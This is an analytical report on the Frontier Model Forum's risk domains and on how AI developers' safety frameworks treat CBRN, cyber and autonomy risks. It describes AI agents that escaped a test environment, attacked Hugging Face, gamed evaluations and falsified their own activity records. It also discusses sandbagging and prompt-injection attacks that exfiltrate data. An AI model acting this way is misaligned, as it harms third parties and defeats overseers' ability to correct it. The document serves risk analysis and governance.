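Such a project also depends on good relations with a government. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology.

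The department does not seem to have announced the result. The order applied to what agencies use, so it did not require Anthropic to turn off its own classifier, but the company would probably need NNSA's help to keep it up to date. Some cooperation with the government continued or resumed. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described tests with US intelligence agencies in June, but these concerned computer security.

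### Whether "nuclear" belongs in CBRN

The Forum's research update makes it harder to treat nuclear weapons as one part of a single CBRN risk. A developer can ask whether a model helps a novice with the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. If the difficult step in making a nuclear weapon is getting past guards, the developer learns much less by asking the same question. Sabotage of a nuclear plant looks more like an attack on critical infrastructure, which the Forum's cyber work partly covers.

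Nuclear risk is still worth tracking because the possible harm is extreme and Anthropic's classifier shows that a company can build safeguards specific to nuclear weapons. Speakers at the Vienna panel also thought the nuclear sector differed from other infrastructure in how much public information an AI system could process for an attacker. Of the Forum's four features, heightened marginal risk has the weakest support here, because the experts could not say how much the newest models add to the risk.

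A shared label such as "CBRN" can also hide how little testing was done on one of the risks it covers. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's more advanced CBRN threshold. Anthropic's summary of its reasons cites biology tasks and a trial of how much the model helped experts, but no nuclear test. The company may have relied on separate classified work with NNSA, but a reader of the summary could not tell whether nuclear risk had affected the conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that information restrictions limited its understanding of the attackers.

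Later that month, Anthropic adopted a new policy. Its 2025 policy had set thresholds that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new commitments as protections that apply when a model reaches thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also keeps nuclear and radiological risks outside its main tracked categories.

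The Forum still classifies nuclear threats under CBRN. It plans to develop more detailed threat models with governments and civil society, along with tests that need no classified information. Until then, a developer that lists nuclear risk in its framework has no shared test for deciding when a model has become dangerous.

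## Autonomous AI behavior on the Forum's list

The Forum's biological, cyber and nuclear threat models mostly start with a person who wants to do harm. Its remaining domain, advanced autonomous behavior, covers dangers that could arise even if everyone using an AI system meant well. The Forum added it to the list in June 2025, seven months after saying there was no broad consensus about it.

The Frontier Model Forum groups two threats under autonomous AI behavior. In one, an AI system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, perhaps because it is pursuing unprogrammed objectives that emerged during training. In the other, AI systems rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating all of AI research and development.

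An agent that alters its own activity log to hide a mistake acts against its developer's intentions, even if it could never design a better model. Automating AI research could pose a risk even if the system does exactly what its developer asked. The Forum is concerned that faster progress could leave less time to deal with other risks and could outpace governance. If a company expected to have 12 months to prepare safeguards for the next dangerous capability, and automated research tripled the pace of progress, the company would have four months.

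The Forum does not explain why it groups the two threats, but both can arise inside the developer's company before any customer has used the model. They could also combine if a system with unintended objectives did the research that shaped its successors.

### A domain without a workstream

Between June 2025 and March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added a workstream on nuclear risk, but none on autonomy.

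The Frontier Model Forum develops shared threat models in its workstreams. It lists them among the aims of its cyber program, along with common evaluations, safeguards and approaches to thresholds. Work on autonomy falls by default to the frameworks program. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page describes general work on evaluation protocols, reporting and the testing of safeguards, and does not mention autonomy. In August 2026 the newest publication on that page was still the June 2025 report.

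As of December 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still does not seem to have announced an autonomy workstream or added autonomy to its mission statement. Its list of publications included nothing devoted to autonomy as a risk domain as of 10 September. On 25 November, its home page described further work to come from the cyber and security workstreams on model safeguards and AI-enabled cyber threats. That passage is about cyber risk, so the omission of autonomy there proves little.

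The Forum has not said why autonomy has no workstream. It may see autonomy as an issue in every domain, since a model that hides its abilities would undermine biology and cyber tests alike. It probably was not waiting for stronger evidence, because it gave nuclear risk a workstream even though its experts could not say how much the newest models add to that risk. The supply of outside experts may matter more. Biology, computer security and nuclear security are established fields with specialists the Forum can invite to meetings, while many of the people who study autonomous AI work for the developers.

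### Threat modeling without an attacker

The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modeling as a way to work out how "various threat actors" might use frontier AI to cause harm. This description fits cases like the small group that wants to shut down a regional electricity company.

Suppose instead that a factory owner asks an agent to reduce the factory's electricity bill. The agent breaks into the electricity company's billing system to change the price and accidentally shuts down part of the network. The damage might be the same, but the analyst can no longer answer most of the questions. There is no attacker whose skills the analyst can describe, and uplift has no meaning because nobody was attempting the harmful task. The obstacles that matter are the limits on the agent's access and the chance that someone notices what it is doing.

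The analyst also needs to know when an agent will break a rule, which capability tests do not measure. With misuse, the analyst can reasonably assume that somebody wants to cause harm, so the main question is whether the model would help them succeed. But an agent's ability to break into a billing system is weak evidence of how often it would do so without being asked.

History doesn't help with autonomy risks either. An analyst of cyberattacks can start with NotPetya, but in June 2025 the Forum called autonomy risks "entirely novel". It also observed that AI frameworks focus more on misuse than risk management does in other industries such as aviation, which deals mainly with unintentional failures. Aviation's methods would suit autonomous behavior better in that they don't assume someone intends harm, but they depend on long records of how aircraft fail.

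The Forum judges marginal risk by comparing a model with existing tools, and this comparison also works differently for autonomous behavior. A criminal who has ten equally good models is hardly more dangerous than one who has a single model, so a company can argue that its model adds little to what is already available. That argument fails if the danger comes from the system itself, because each new system adds its own risk even when similar ones already exist. If ten companies each had a 2% chance per year of losing control of an agent that then did serious damage, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 18%.

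Threat modeling is still possible. The Forum says analysts can also start from a model's capabilities and ask how these might "inadvertently lead to harm", and it recommends forecasting studies and tabletop exercises, which do not need an attacker. Analysts could also treat the AI system as the adversary, much as a security department plans for a dishonest employee. They would list what the system can reach, what it could do there, and which checks it would have to get past.

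This assumes a motive only for planning purposes, much as a company can lock its records room without believing that any particular clerk is a thief. Someone could still object that there is little evidence for such a motive, and the Forum warns developers against becoming too speculative. The Forum could have adapted its method to include this assumption, but it has not published a threat model for autonomy that does so.

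### Testing for autonomous abilities

The Forum's most detailed advice on testing for autonomy is in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report published in April 2025, two months before the Forum added autonomous behavior to its list. The report covers tests for CBRN, cyber and "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior", mainly autonomous AI research. According to the Forum, some developers also test whether models can deceive people and undermine control.

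The report leaves out ways of checking whether a model is aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. It therefore covers automated AI research more fully than systems whose aims conflict with human intentions. For those systems, it covers only some of the abilities that would make them dangerous.

A relative capability assessment, one of three kinds of assessment the Forum describes, compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. For autonomous abilities, developers might use SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Developers can finish these tests within days, and the Forum says the tests are often enough for a model that improves only slightly on its predecessor. They are less reliable when a model is close to a dangerous threshold, because a small gain in score could then mean a real gain in danger.

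A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model has an ability that the harm requires. The Forum's example for autonomy is RE-Bench, a benchmark from the research organization METR that compares models with human experts on research engineering tasks. If a model does much worse than the experts, it probably cannot automate AI research.

A good score is harder to interpret. Suppose a research team spends 60% of its time writing and debugging code, and a model takes over all of that work and finishes it almost instantly. The team still has to do the other 40%, so it works 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). If the model also takes over most of the work of planning experiments and interpreting results, leaving people with 5% of the original work, the team works 20 times as fast. This ignores the time experiments take to run, but it shows that most of the acceleration could come late in the automation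 of research. A model could match experts at coding long before it came close to automating the whole process, and a coding test would not show how much work was left to automate.

In a threat simulation assessment, the developer acts out a large part of a dangerous scenario in a safe setting. For misuse, researchers can compare people who have the model with people who don't. The Forum says developers use different approaches for autonomous risks, and its example is a simulated cyberattack in which a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in test software without human guidance. The Forum does not describe a simulation of automated AI research or of a model that deceives its developer.

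All these tests depend on the model doing its best. A model that deliberately performs badly, or "sandbags", could look safer than it is. In April 2025 the Forum said this did not yet appear to be a significant risk, though some developers had begun to cross-check models' answers and analyze their reasoning. The Forum's January 2026 issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, discusses the idea that people could detect deception or unintended goals by reading the step-by-step reasoning that advanced models write before they answer.

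### When the test is the danger

In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says that misuse by attackers with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can test for it late. But autonomous abilities might lead a model to take "unanticipated actions even in controlled settings", so developers have to worry about such a model while they are still training and testing it.

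The Forum's advice on testing for misuse can increase the risk from autonomous behavior. It recommends testing versions of a model that refuse fewer requests, sometimes with extra training in the abilities of concern, because determined attackers may be able to remove a model's refusals. This gives a better estimate of what an attacker could get from the model, but it also means the developer is running a system with strong abilities and weaker restraints. The Forum recommends isolated test environments, limited access and reliable monitoring in some cases, but it does not explain how to judge whether an environment is secure enough to contain the model.

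### The agent as a target

The Forum returned to agents in March 2026, responding to a request for information from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists four concerns. The first is "rogue action", meaning that an agent behaves in unintended or harmful ways or breaks policy.

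This sounds like the June 2025 definition, but the Forum names prompt injection as a main cause of the risk. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions where a model will read and follow them, such as in the text of a web page. The other three concerns are exposure of sensitive data, corrupted training data, and badly configured agents. The Forum mentions that agents can develop complex behavior that nobody programmed, but most of its advice is about protecting agents from outsiders. Its only comment on interactions between agents is that they raise new risks and create opportunities for defenders.

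The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026) calls "misaligned agent actions" the chief security challenge, and defines them as consequential actions outside the scope that people intended for the agent. The possible causes it lists are misaligned instructions, manipulation by an attacker, and errors that build up over many steps. It does not list objectives that the system acquired in training, which was the example the Forum gave a year earlier.

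Most of the brief is about three ways an attacker can hijack somebody else's agent: prompt injection, gradual corruption of the agent's memory, and tampering with the tools it uses. The Forum says protections against these attacks may also help against accidents. The brief leaves out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which the Forum had covered in February.

In the Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions that make an agent collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent can read untrusted material, see private data and send messages out. Security specialists call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and one proposal is never to give an agent all three abilities at once. If the agent can write only to approved addresses, it cannot send the stolen messages to the attacker.

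This is a good rule against the thief, who cannot change the agent's permissions by sending an email. It is weaker against an agent that looks for ways around its own limits, because taking away its ability to send messages stops it only if it cannot find another way to send them.

The Forum also recommends that a person approve risky or irreversible steps. It admits that this becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel, and that people who click through approval requests may provide only an "illusion of oversight". These problems apply to accidents as much as to attacks, so parts of the brief are useful for the autonomy domain, though the Forum did not write it for that purpose.

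In one sentence, the Forum comes close to treating the agent itself as the threat. It says agents working inside an organization could pose insider threats, which it defines to include both intentional and unintentional harm, but it doesn't develop the idea into a threat model.

The Forum has written about "advanced autonomous behavior", "model autonomy", "rogue action", "misaligned agent actions" and "loss of control" without explaining how the terms relate. A company looking for the Forum's guidance on the June 2025 domain would have to guess which of these texts apply to that domain.

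### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident occurred six weeks after the agent-security brief. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one it had not released. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between the agents. But about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They also found ways to falsify or delete records of their own activity. These findings come from a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

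The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reported that some of the test tasks were effectively impossible and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI did not intend the attack and that no human operator directed it.

The incident clearly fits part of the Forum's definition, because the agents used their abilities in a way that conflicted with human intentions. It is less clear that they had objectives of their own. Breaking into another company may have been a way to get a good score on a test, which is what OpenAI had asked for. The falsified records are more troubling, because an agent that hides what it did is harder to correct, but the agents may have falsified them to keep the score.

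Both interpretations appear in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a summary of the panel's findings from 21 September. The panel of 40 experts, convened by the UN General Assembly, says the default interpretation is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its more serious concern is that current training methods may give agents aims that nobody chose, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

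If the cause was poor security, the Forum's existing advice on isolating agents was right and OpenAI needed to apply it better. OpenAI's response, which included more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, is consistent with that. If training instead produces agents that work against their limits, better isolation may hold only until agents become good enough to plan around it. The public evidence supports the security explanation more firmly, because the gaps in OpenAI's defenses are documented, while the agents' goals are inferred from their behavior. However, poor security explains only how the agents got out, and the question of why so many of them tried remains open.

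### Whether the Forum had described it

The Forum had published most of the elements of the incident, but in separate places.

| Forum publication | Main source of the threat | What it covers of the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Capability Assessments*, April 2025 | For autonomy, the model itself | Unexpected actions in controlled settings, with no account of how they might happen |
| Taxonomy report, June 2025 | For autonomy, the model itself | A definition that fits, with no steps leading to harm |
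| Cyber report, February 2026 | People who use models to attack | The hacking abilities, on the assumption that someone wants an attack |
| Response to CAISI, March 2026 | Mainly people who manipulate agents | "Rogue action", and one sentence on agents that interact |
| Agent-security brief, June 2026 | Mainly people who manipulate agents | Isolation and network limits, chiefly for agents already in use |

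None of these is a threat model of the incident. The closest is the Forum's April 2025 warning, issued 15 months before the attack. To make it a threat model, the Forum would have had to specify what a model might do in a test, which limits it might get past, and who outside the company could be harmed.

The Forum could have predicted, in general terms, that an agent under test might leave its environment to get a better score, because it had already written about models that manipulate evaluations and models that exploit software without human help. It would be unfair to expect it to have also predicted a shared message board or the choice of Hugging Face.

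The June 2026 brief would also have been an imperfect guide to preventing the incident. It covers agents in benign use and includes only accidents that harm users. OpenAI's agents were being tested, and they harmed a company that had not asked them to do anything. The brief's technical advice on isolation still applied, but a team running an internal test could easily have concluded that the brief did not cover its work.

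The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Forum could use this simple structure, and a developer can examine each condition without imagining an attacker. The Forum has published a good deal about abilities and environments but very little about how to detect a misaligned goal.

The panel's definition would also help distinguish loss of control from misuse. Under that definition, humans have lost control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its July 2026 biology brief, the Forum used "loss of control" for agents that carry out harmful work with little human involvement. But a terrorist could start such an agent and remain able to stop it, which would be misuse under the panel's definition.

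The incident was not an extreme harm by the Forum's standard of severity, since there are no reports of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage. It matters to the list as a precedent, because developers now have one detailed public case to study. It also strengthens the claim that there is a credible path from a model to harm without human intent. But it provides little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, and none about the threat from automated AI research.

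### What the Forum has said since

The Forum does not seem to have published a statement on the incident or a threat model that draws on it. Its only issue brief between the attack and 10 September was the one on agents and biological tools. Its next major publication was the jailbreak framework for cyber threats.

Tom's Hardware introduced that framework by recalling recent headlines about AI models slipping their safeguards, but the framework would not help rate the Hugging Face incident. Two of its four scores depend on how easily a person could find and use a jailbreak, and nobody was using one on the models in July.

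The Forum may have done more in private. Its information-sharing agreement names model autonomy as a capability of concern, so OpenAI could have given other members details that the public has not seen. The public silence also has ordinary explanations. The Forum's board consists of representatives of its members, so criticizing one of them over an accident would be awkward. Five months is also not long for the Forum, whose guidance on cyberattackers took much longer to appear.

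OpenAI has been more open than the Forum. In September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior and announced a system for reporting such incidents, according to The Indian Express. These cases give the Forum material for the historical analysis that it said was missing in June 2025. The Forum had not published a revised taxonomy by 10 September, so its only definition of the domain still came from a report that called these risks entirely novel.

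## How members' own frameworks line up with the Forum's domains

The Forum drew its three domains from its members' frameworks, so they show how much the members agreed. Between September 2023 and July 2026, the six companies published at least 17 versions of these frameworks, nine of them Anthropic's. In the table, "threshold" means an enabling capability threshold.

| Company and date | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy and automated AI research |
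|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | General threshold for catastrophic misuse | Same general threshold | Threshold for autonomous replication |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Threshold for CBRN weapons | Listed for investigation, no threshold | Replication demoted to a checkpoint; AI research threshold added |
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | Threshold for help to state programs added | No threshold | AI research threshold split in two |
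| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | Chemical and biological only | No threshold | Misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tracked | Tracked | Model autonomy tracked |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; other autonomy risks moved to research |
| Google, May 2024 | Biological only | Threshold | Thresholds for autonomy and AI research |
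| Google, February 2025 | Widened to CBRN | Threshold | AI research and deceptive alignment; separate autonomy threshold dropped |
| Google, September 2025 | CBRN | Threshold | AI research and misalignment |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological only | Threshold | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN | Threshold | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN | Threshold | Automated AI research |

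Anthropic's July 2026 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework were most likely the versions in force in December 2026. The rows for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon stop in 2025, and any of those companies could have revised its framework during 2026.

### Anthropic narrows its list

Anthropic's first policy had one threshold for catastrophic misuse in general and another for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company set a specific threshold for CBRN weapons and replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the replication abilities the company had originally considered would not call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly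 advance AI development.

Anthropic never set a separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its October 2024 policy put cyber operations on a short list of abilities that the company would investigate and that might need stronger safeguards later. Anthropic promised to consult experts and run tests but did not specify a level of ability as a threshold.

The July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold either. Its changelog does not show one being removed since the rewrite of 24 February 2026, so the rewritten policy very likely never had one. Eleven days before that rewrite, the Forum had reported that every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. That was a fair description of Anthropic's older policy, but probably not of the rewritten one.

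Anthropic was still concerned about cyber risk, as its elaborate sorting of cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 shows. A likely reason for leaving it out is the company's definition of "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that did $30 billion of damage would meet the Forum's standard of severity but fall well short of Anthropic's. Anthropic does not give this as its reason, though it does say that it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most.

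Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic must publish a record of what changed. Cyber safeguards outside the policy do not go through that procedure, so the omission makes them easier to change. The policy requires regular public Risk Reports on a minimum set of dangers, and Anthropic could voluntarily add cyber to those reports.

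After the rewrite, two of Anthropic's weapons thresholds remain, both for chemical and biological weapons. One covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the second if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. This test is more demanding than the Forum's shared threshold for novices, and Anthropic judges it against the best AI models of 2023.

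Anthropic now has an autonomy threshold for misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to deceive. It worries that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Its other autonomy threshold covers automated research. Together, the two thresholds match the two threats that the Forum put under one heading in June 2025.

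### OpenAI separates what it tracks from what it studies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion. The *Preparedness Framework* that took effect in April 2025 replaced them with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved much of what had fallen under "CBRN" and "model autonomy" into a new group of research categories.

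OpenAI's research categories included nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and long-range autonomy. "Long-range autonomy" meant a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it, enough to cause a severe harm such as a cyberattack. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI used the research categories for dangers it understood poorly or could not yet test well. For a tracked category, OpenAI sets levels of ability and has to have safeguards ready when a model reaches them. For a research category, it develops threat models and tests but sets no levels, so no model can trigger that requirement.

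In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI described the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas were "being downgraded and excluded", and warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

OpenAI's approach has some merit. A threshold that nobody can test for may reassure the public without protecting anyone, and the company did at least name the dangers it had set aside. But the dangers that are hardest to measure could also arrive with little warning. The framework's cyber category covered the ability of OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face in July 2026. Their readiness to do it unasked, and to falsify records afterwards, fell mostly under long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, for which the framework had no thresholds.

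The following month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI also said that the wider tightening was not solely a response to Hugging Face.

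OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement framework by the start of December. When it designated Astra a Critical cyber model on 1 September, it still pointed readers to the April 2025 framework. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers sandboxes during research, close monitoring of models used inside the company, and protections after release. Both texts suggest that the new framework will cover dangers during development much more fully, but neither makes clear whether long-range autonomy will become a tracked category.

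OpenAI already had a second document with a different list. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said the older framework remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on loss of control, a risk that the April 2025 list of tracked categories does not name and that the older framework had mostly left under research.

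### Google and the February 2025 frameworks

Google's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, Google widened biosecurity to CBRN and dropped the separate autonomy threshold, which had described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. It also added a section on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model deliberately undermines human control, and proposed to watch for models that could reason well enough about their own situation to do this. The September 2025 version kept this risk under misalignment and added harmful manipulation.

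Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all stopped treating self-replication as a separate threshold between October 2024 and April 2025. Two months later, the Forum published its definition of advanced autonomous behavior, which does not mention replication. The definition seems to reflect the changes its members had just made.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and they treated autonomy differently. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not autonomy, which appeared only as a feature of some cyberattacks. Microsoft included "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help, including AI research. Amazon had a threshold for automated AI research but not for autonomy more broadly.

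Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had no threshold for a system that acts against human intentions. In June 2025 only Google had defined ability levels with that danger in mind. OpenAI had related research categories, and Anthropic treated misaligned goals mainly as something to rule out once a model could automate research. So at most three members supported this half of the Forum's autonomy domain, and only Google had given it separate levels.

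### Different thresholds for automated research

Five of the six companies had a threshold that covered automated AI research, but the thresholds ask different questions.

| Company | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career assistant. Critical: a model replaces top researchers, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
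| Google, February 2025 | A model can fully automate an AI research team at comparable cost, or progress runs at about twice its 2020–2024 pace |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High: a model completes general tasks worth days of human labor, or most coding tasks at expert level. Critical: tasks worth weeks |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A model can replace human researchers and automate the whole development of frontier models |

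In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, a company would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since research also needs computing time and other inputs.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to address a case that had come up in discussion. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restored the old pace, AI would be responsible for a doubling. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, however, because the overall pace had not risen. The company is trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

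If AI tools tripled the pace of progress and kept it there, they would probably cross both Google's 2025 threshold and Anthropic's. They would probably reach OpenAI's High level but would not meet its speed test for Critical, which requires a fivefold increase. Microsoft's assessment would depend on how long a task the model could finish alone, not on the speed of the industry. The Forum's survey would still list all five companies as covering autonomy.

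### What "two or more of three" says about agreement

The Frontier Model Forum claimed only "two or more" domains for each company because coverage varied across the member frameworks of June 2025. All six companies had a threshold for at least biological weapons. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI also had thresholds for cyber and autonomy. Anthropic had one for autonomy but was only investigating cyber, and Meta had one for cyber but not autonomy.

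"Two or more" was therefore the strongest claim the Forum could make about thresholds that was true of all six members. A count by domain would have shown which companies disagreed and about what.

Any two companies that each cover two of the three domains must share at least one, but all six may have no domain in common. For example, two companies could cover CBRN and cyber, two cyber and autonomy, and two CBRN and autonomy. The Forum's sentence would still be true, but only four companies would cover each domain.

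It also counts a company as covering CBRN whether the company tracks one kind of weapon or all four. At the time, Meta's thresholds left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and OpenAI had just dropped them from its own. Only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon still covered all four kinds. After Anthropic rewrote its framework, at most three companies did.

The Forum's finding would still hold after that rewrite. Anthropic, a founding member, stopped listing cyber and half of CBRN, but it still lists risks in two domains. The finding is therefore not a very sensitive measure of agreement.

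Consensus among members is strongest on biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. The companies accepted costs and inconvenience for their customers because of the same danger, which is better evidence of agreement than a shared heading in their frameworks.

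### Who had the list first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published lists of risk domains by May 2024, six months before the Forum published its own. The Forum cited their frameworks in its November 2024 brief, so these three companies appear to have influenced the Forum rather than the other way around.

The three later frameworks, from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are a better test because they were published about three months after the brief. If the companies had simply followed it, all three would have listed only CBRN and cyber risks. Microsoft and Amazon also included autonomy, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done before them. Meta listed only cyber risks and the chemical and biological parts of CBRN.

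Meta is therefore the company most likely to have taken its domains from the Forum, though the fit is imperfect. Meta releases many models openly and has long been skeptical of claims that AI might escape control, which is reason enough for it to leave out autonomy without the Forum's influence.

Of the 12 frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum counted in April 2025, six came from companies that were not members: Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI. Magic, a small developer of coding models, had published its framework in July 2024. Its list of risks included cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons, so it covered all three of the Forum's domains four months before the Forum named two of them.

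The changes members have made to their frameworks since June 2025 aren't evidence of the Forum's influence either. Google's September 2025 version covers all three domains, but so did its previous one. Anthropic, the only member known to have rewritten its list from scratch after the Forum reported its consensus, moved away from that consensus on cyber and CBRN.

### Matching words

The closest match in wording is in how to choose risks. Meta's February 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework each set criteria for this, and both companies required a risk to meet all of them.

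| Forum, June 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | Net new | Net new |
| Severity and scale | Catastrophic | Severe |
| Credibility | Plausible | Plausible |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Measurable |

The Forum's four features are Meta's four criteria reworded, but the Forum did not copy Meta or OpenAI exactly. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm includes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, ten times the Forum's figure. The Forum also did not adopt the rule that a risk must meet every criterion.

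OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable before it can be a tracked category, which is why it placed long-range autonomy under research. The Forum has no such requirement, so it could put autonomous behavior on its list.

Here too, members published before the Forum did. But Meta and OpenAI used the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" within about ten weeks of each other, and two competitors are unlikely to have come up with it independently. OpenAI may have taken it from Meta's published text. Staff from both companies may instead have worked it out together in Forum meetings, in which case the Forum shaped two members' frameworks before it published anything on the subject. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct, but the shared phrase is probably the best available evidence that the Forum had some private influence.

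Other shared wording more likely came from the companies than from the Forum. The Forum noted in its June 2025 report that Amazon called its thresholds "Critical Capability Thresholds" and Google called its own "Critical Capability Levels". Amazon very likely adapted Google's term. The Forum's own term, "enabling capability threshold", is not among the names it recorded for members' thresholds, and Anthropic still used "capability thresholds" in July 2026.

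The Forum also used "known chemical weapons amongst low and moderate-skilled actors" as an example of threat modeling, which is close to how Meta had described one of its outcomes four months earlier. The Forum's brief may have influenced Google's move from "biosecurity" to "CBRN" three months later, though Anthropic and OpenAI were already using the broader label.

Direct acknowledgments of the Forum's influence are scarce. Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not name the Forum and refers only to advocacy through "industry groups". Its changelog attributes the revisions to Anthropic's own experience and internal discussion. A framework that mentions the Forum as a body the company works with shows only that the two are in contact, which nobody disputes. A statement from a member's staff that the Forum had changed the company's list of risks would be much stronger evidence, but none appears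 to be public.

Blockchain News reports that Anthropic, in a review of its first two policies, credited them with influencing other companies, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's came eight months after, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming influence.

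### Other reasons the lists agree

The Seoul commitments explain the timing of the later frameworks. The signatories promised to publish by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the summit or at its start, as did Google with the second version of its own. The Forum's brief may have helped the companies write these documents, but their public deadline did not depend on it. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, but the commitments did not name any risk domains, so they cannot explain why the companies' lists of domains are similar.

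On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including all six that later made up the Forum's membership. The companies agreed to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, for cyber capabilities, and for the capacity to copy themselves, which is an early form of the autonomy risk. These tests cover most of the Forum's later list, and every member had agreed to them before any of them had a framework.

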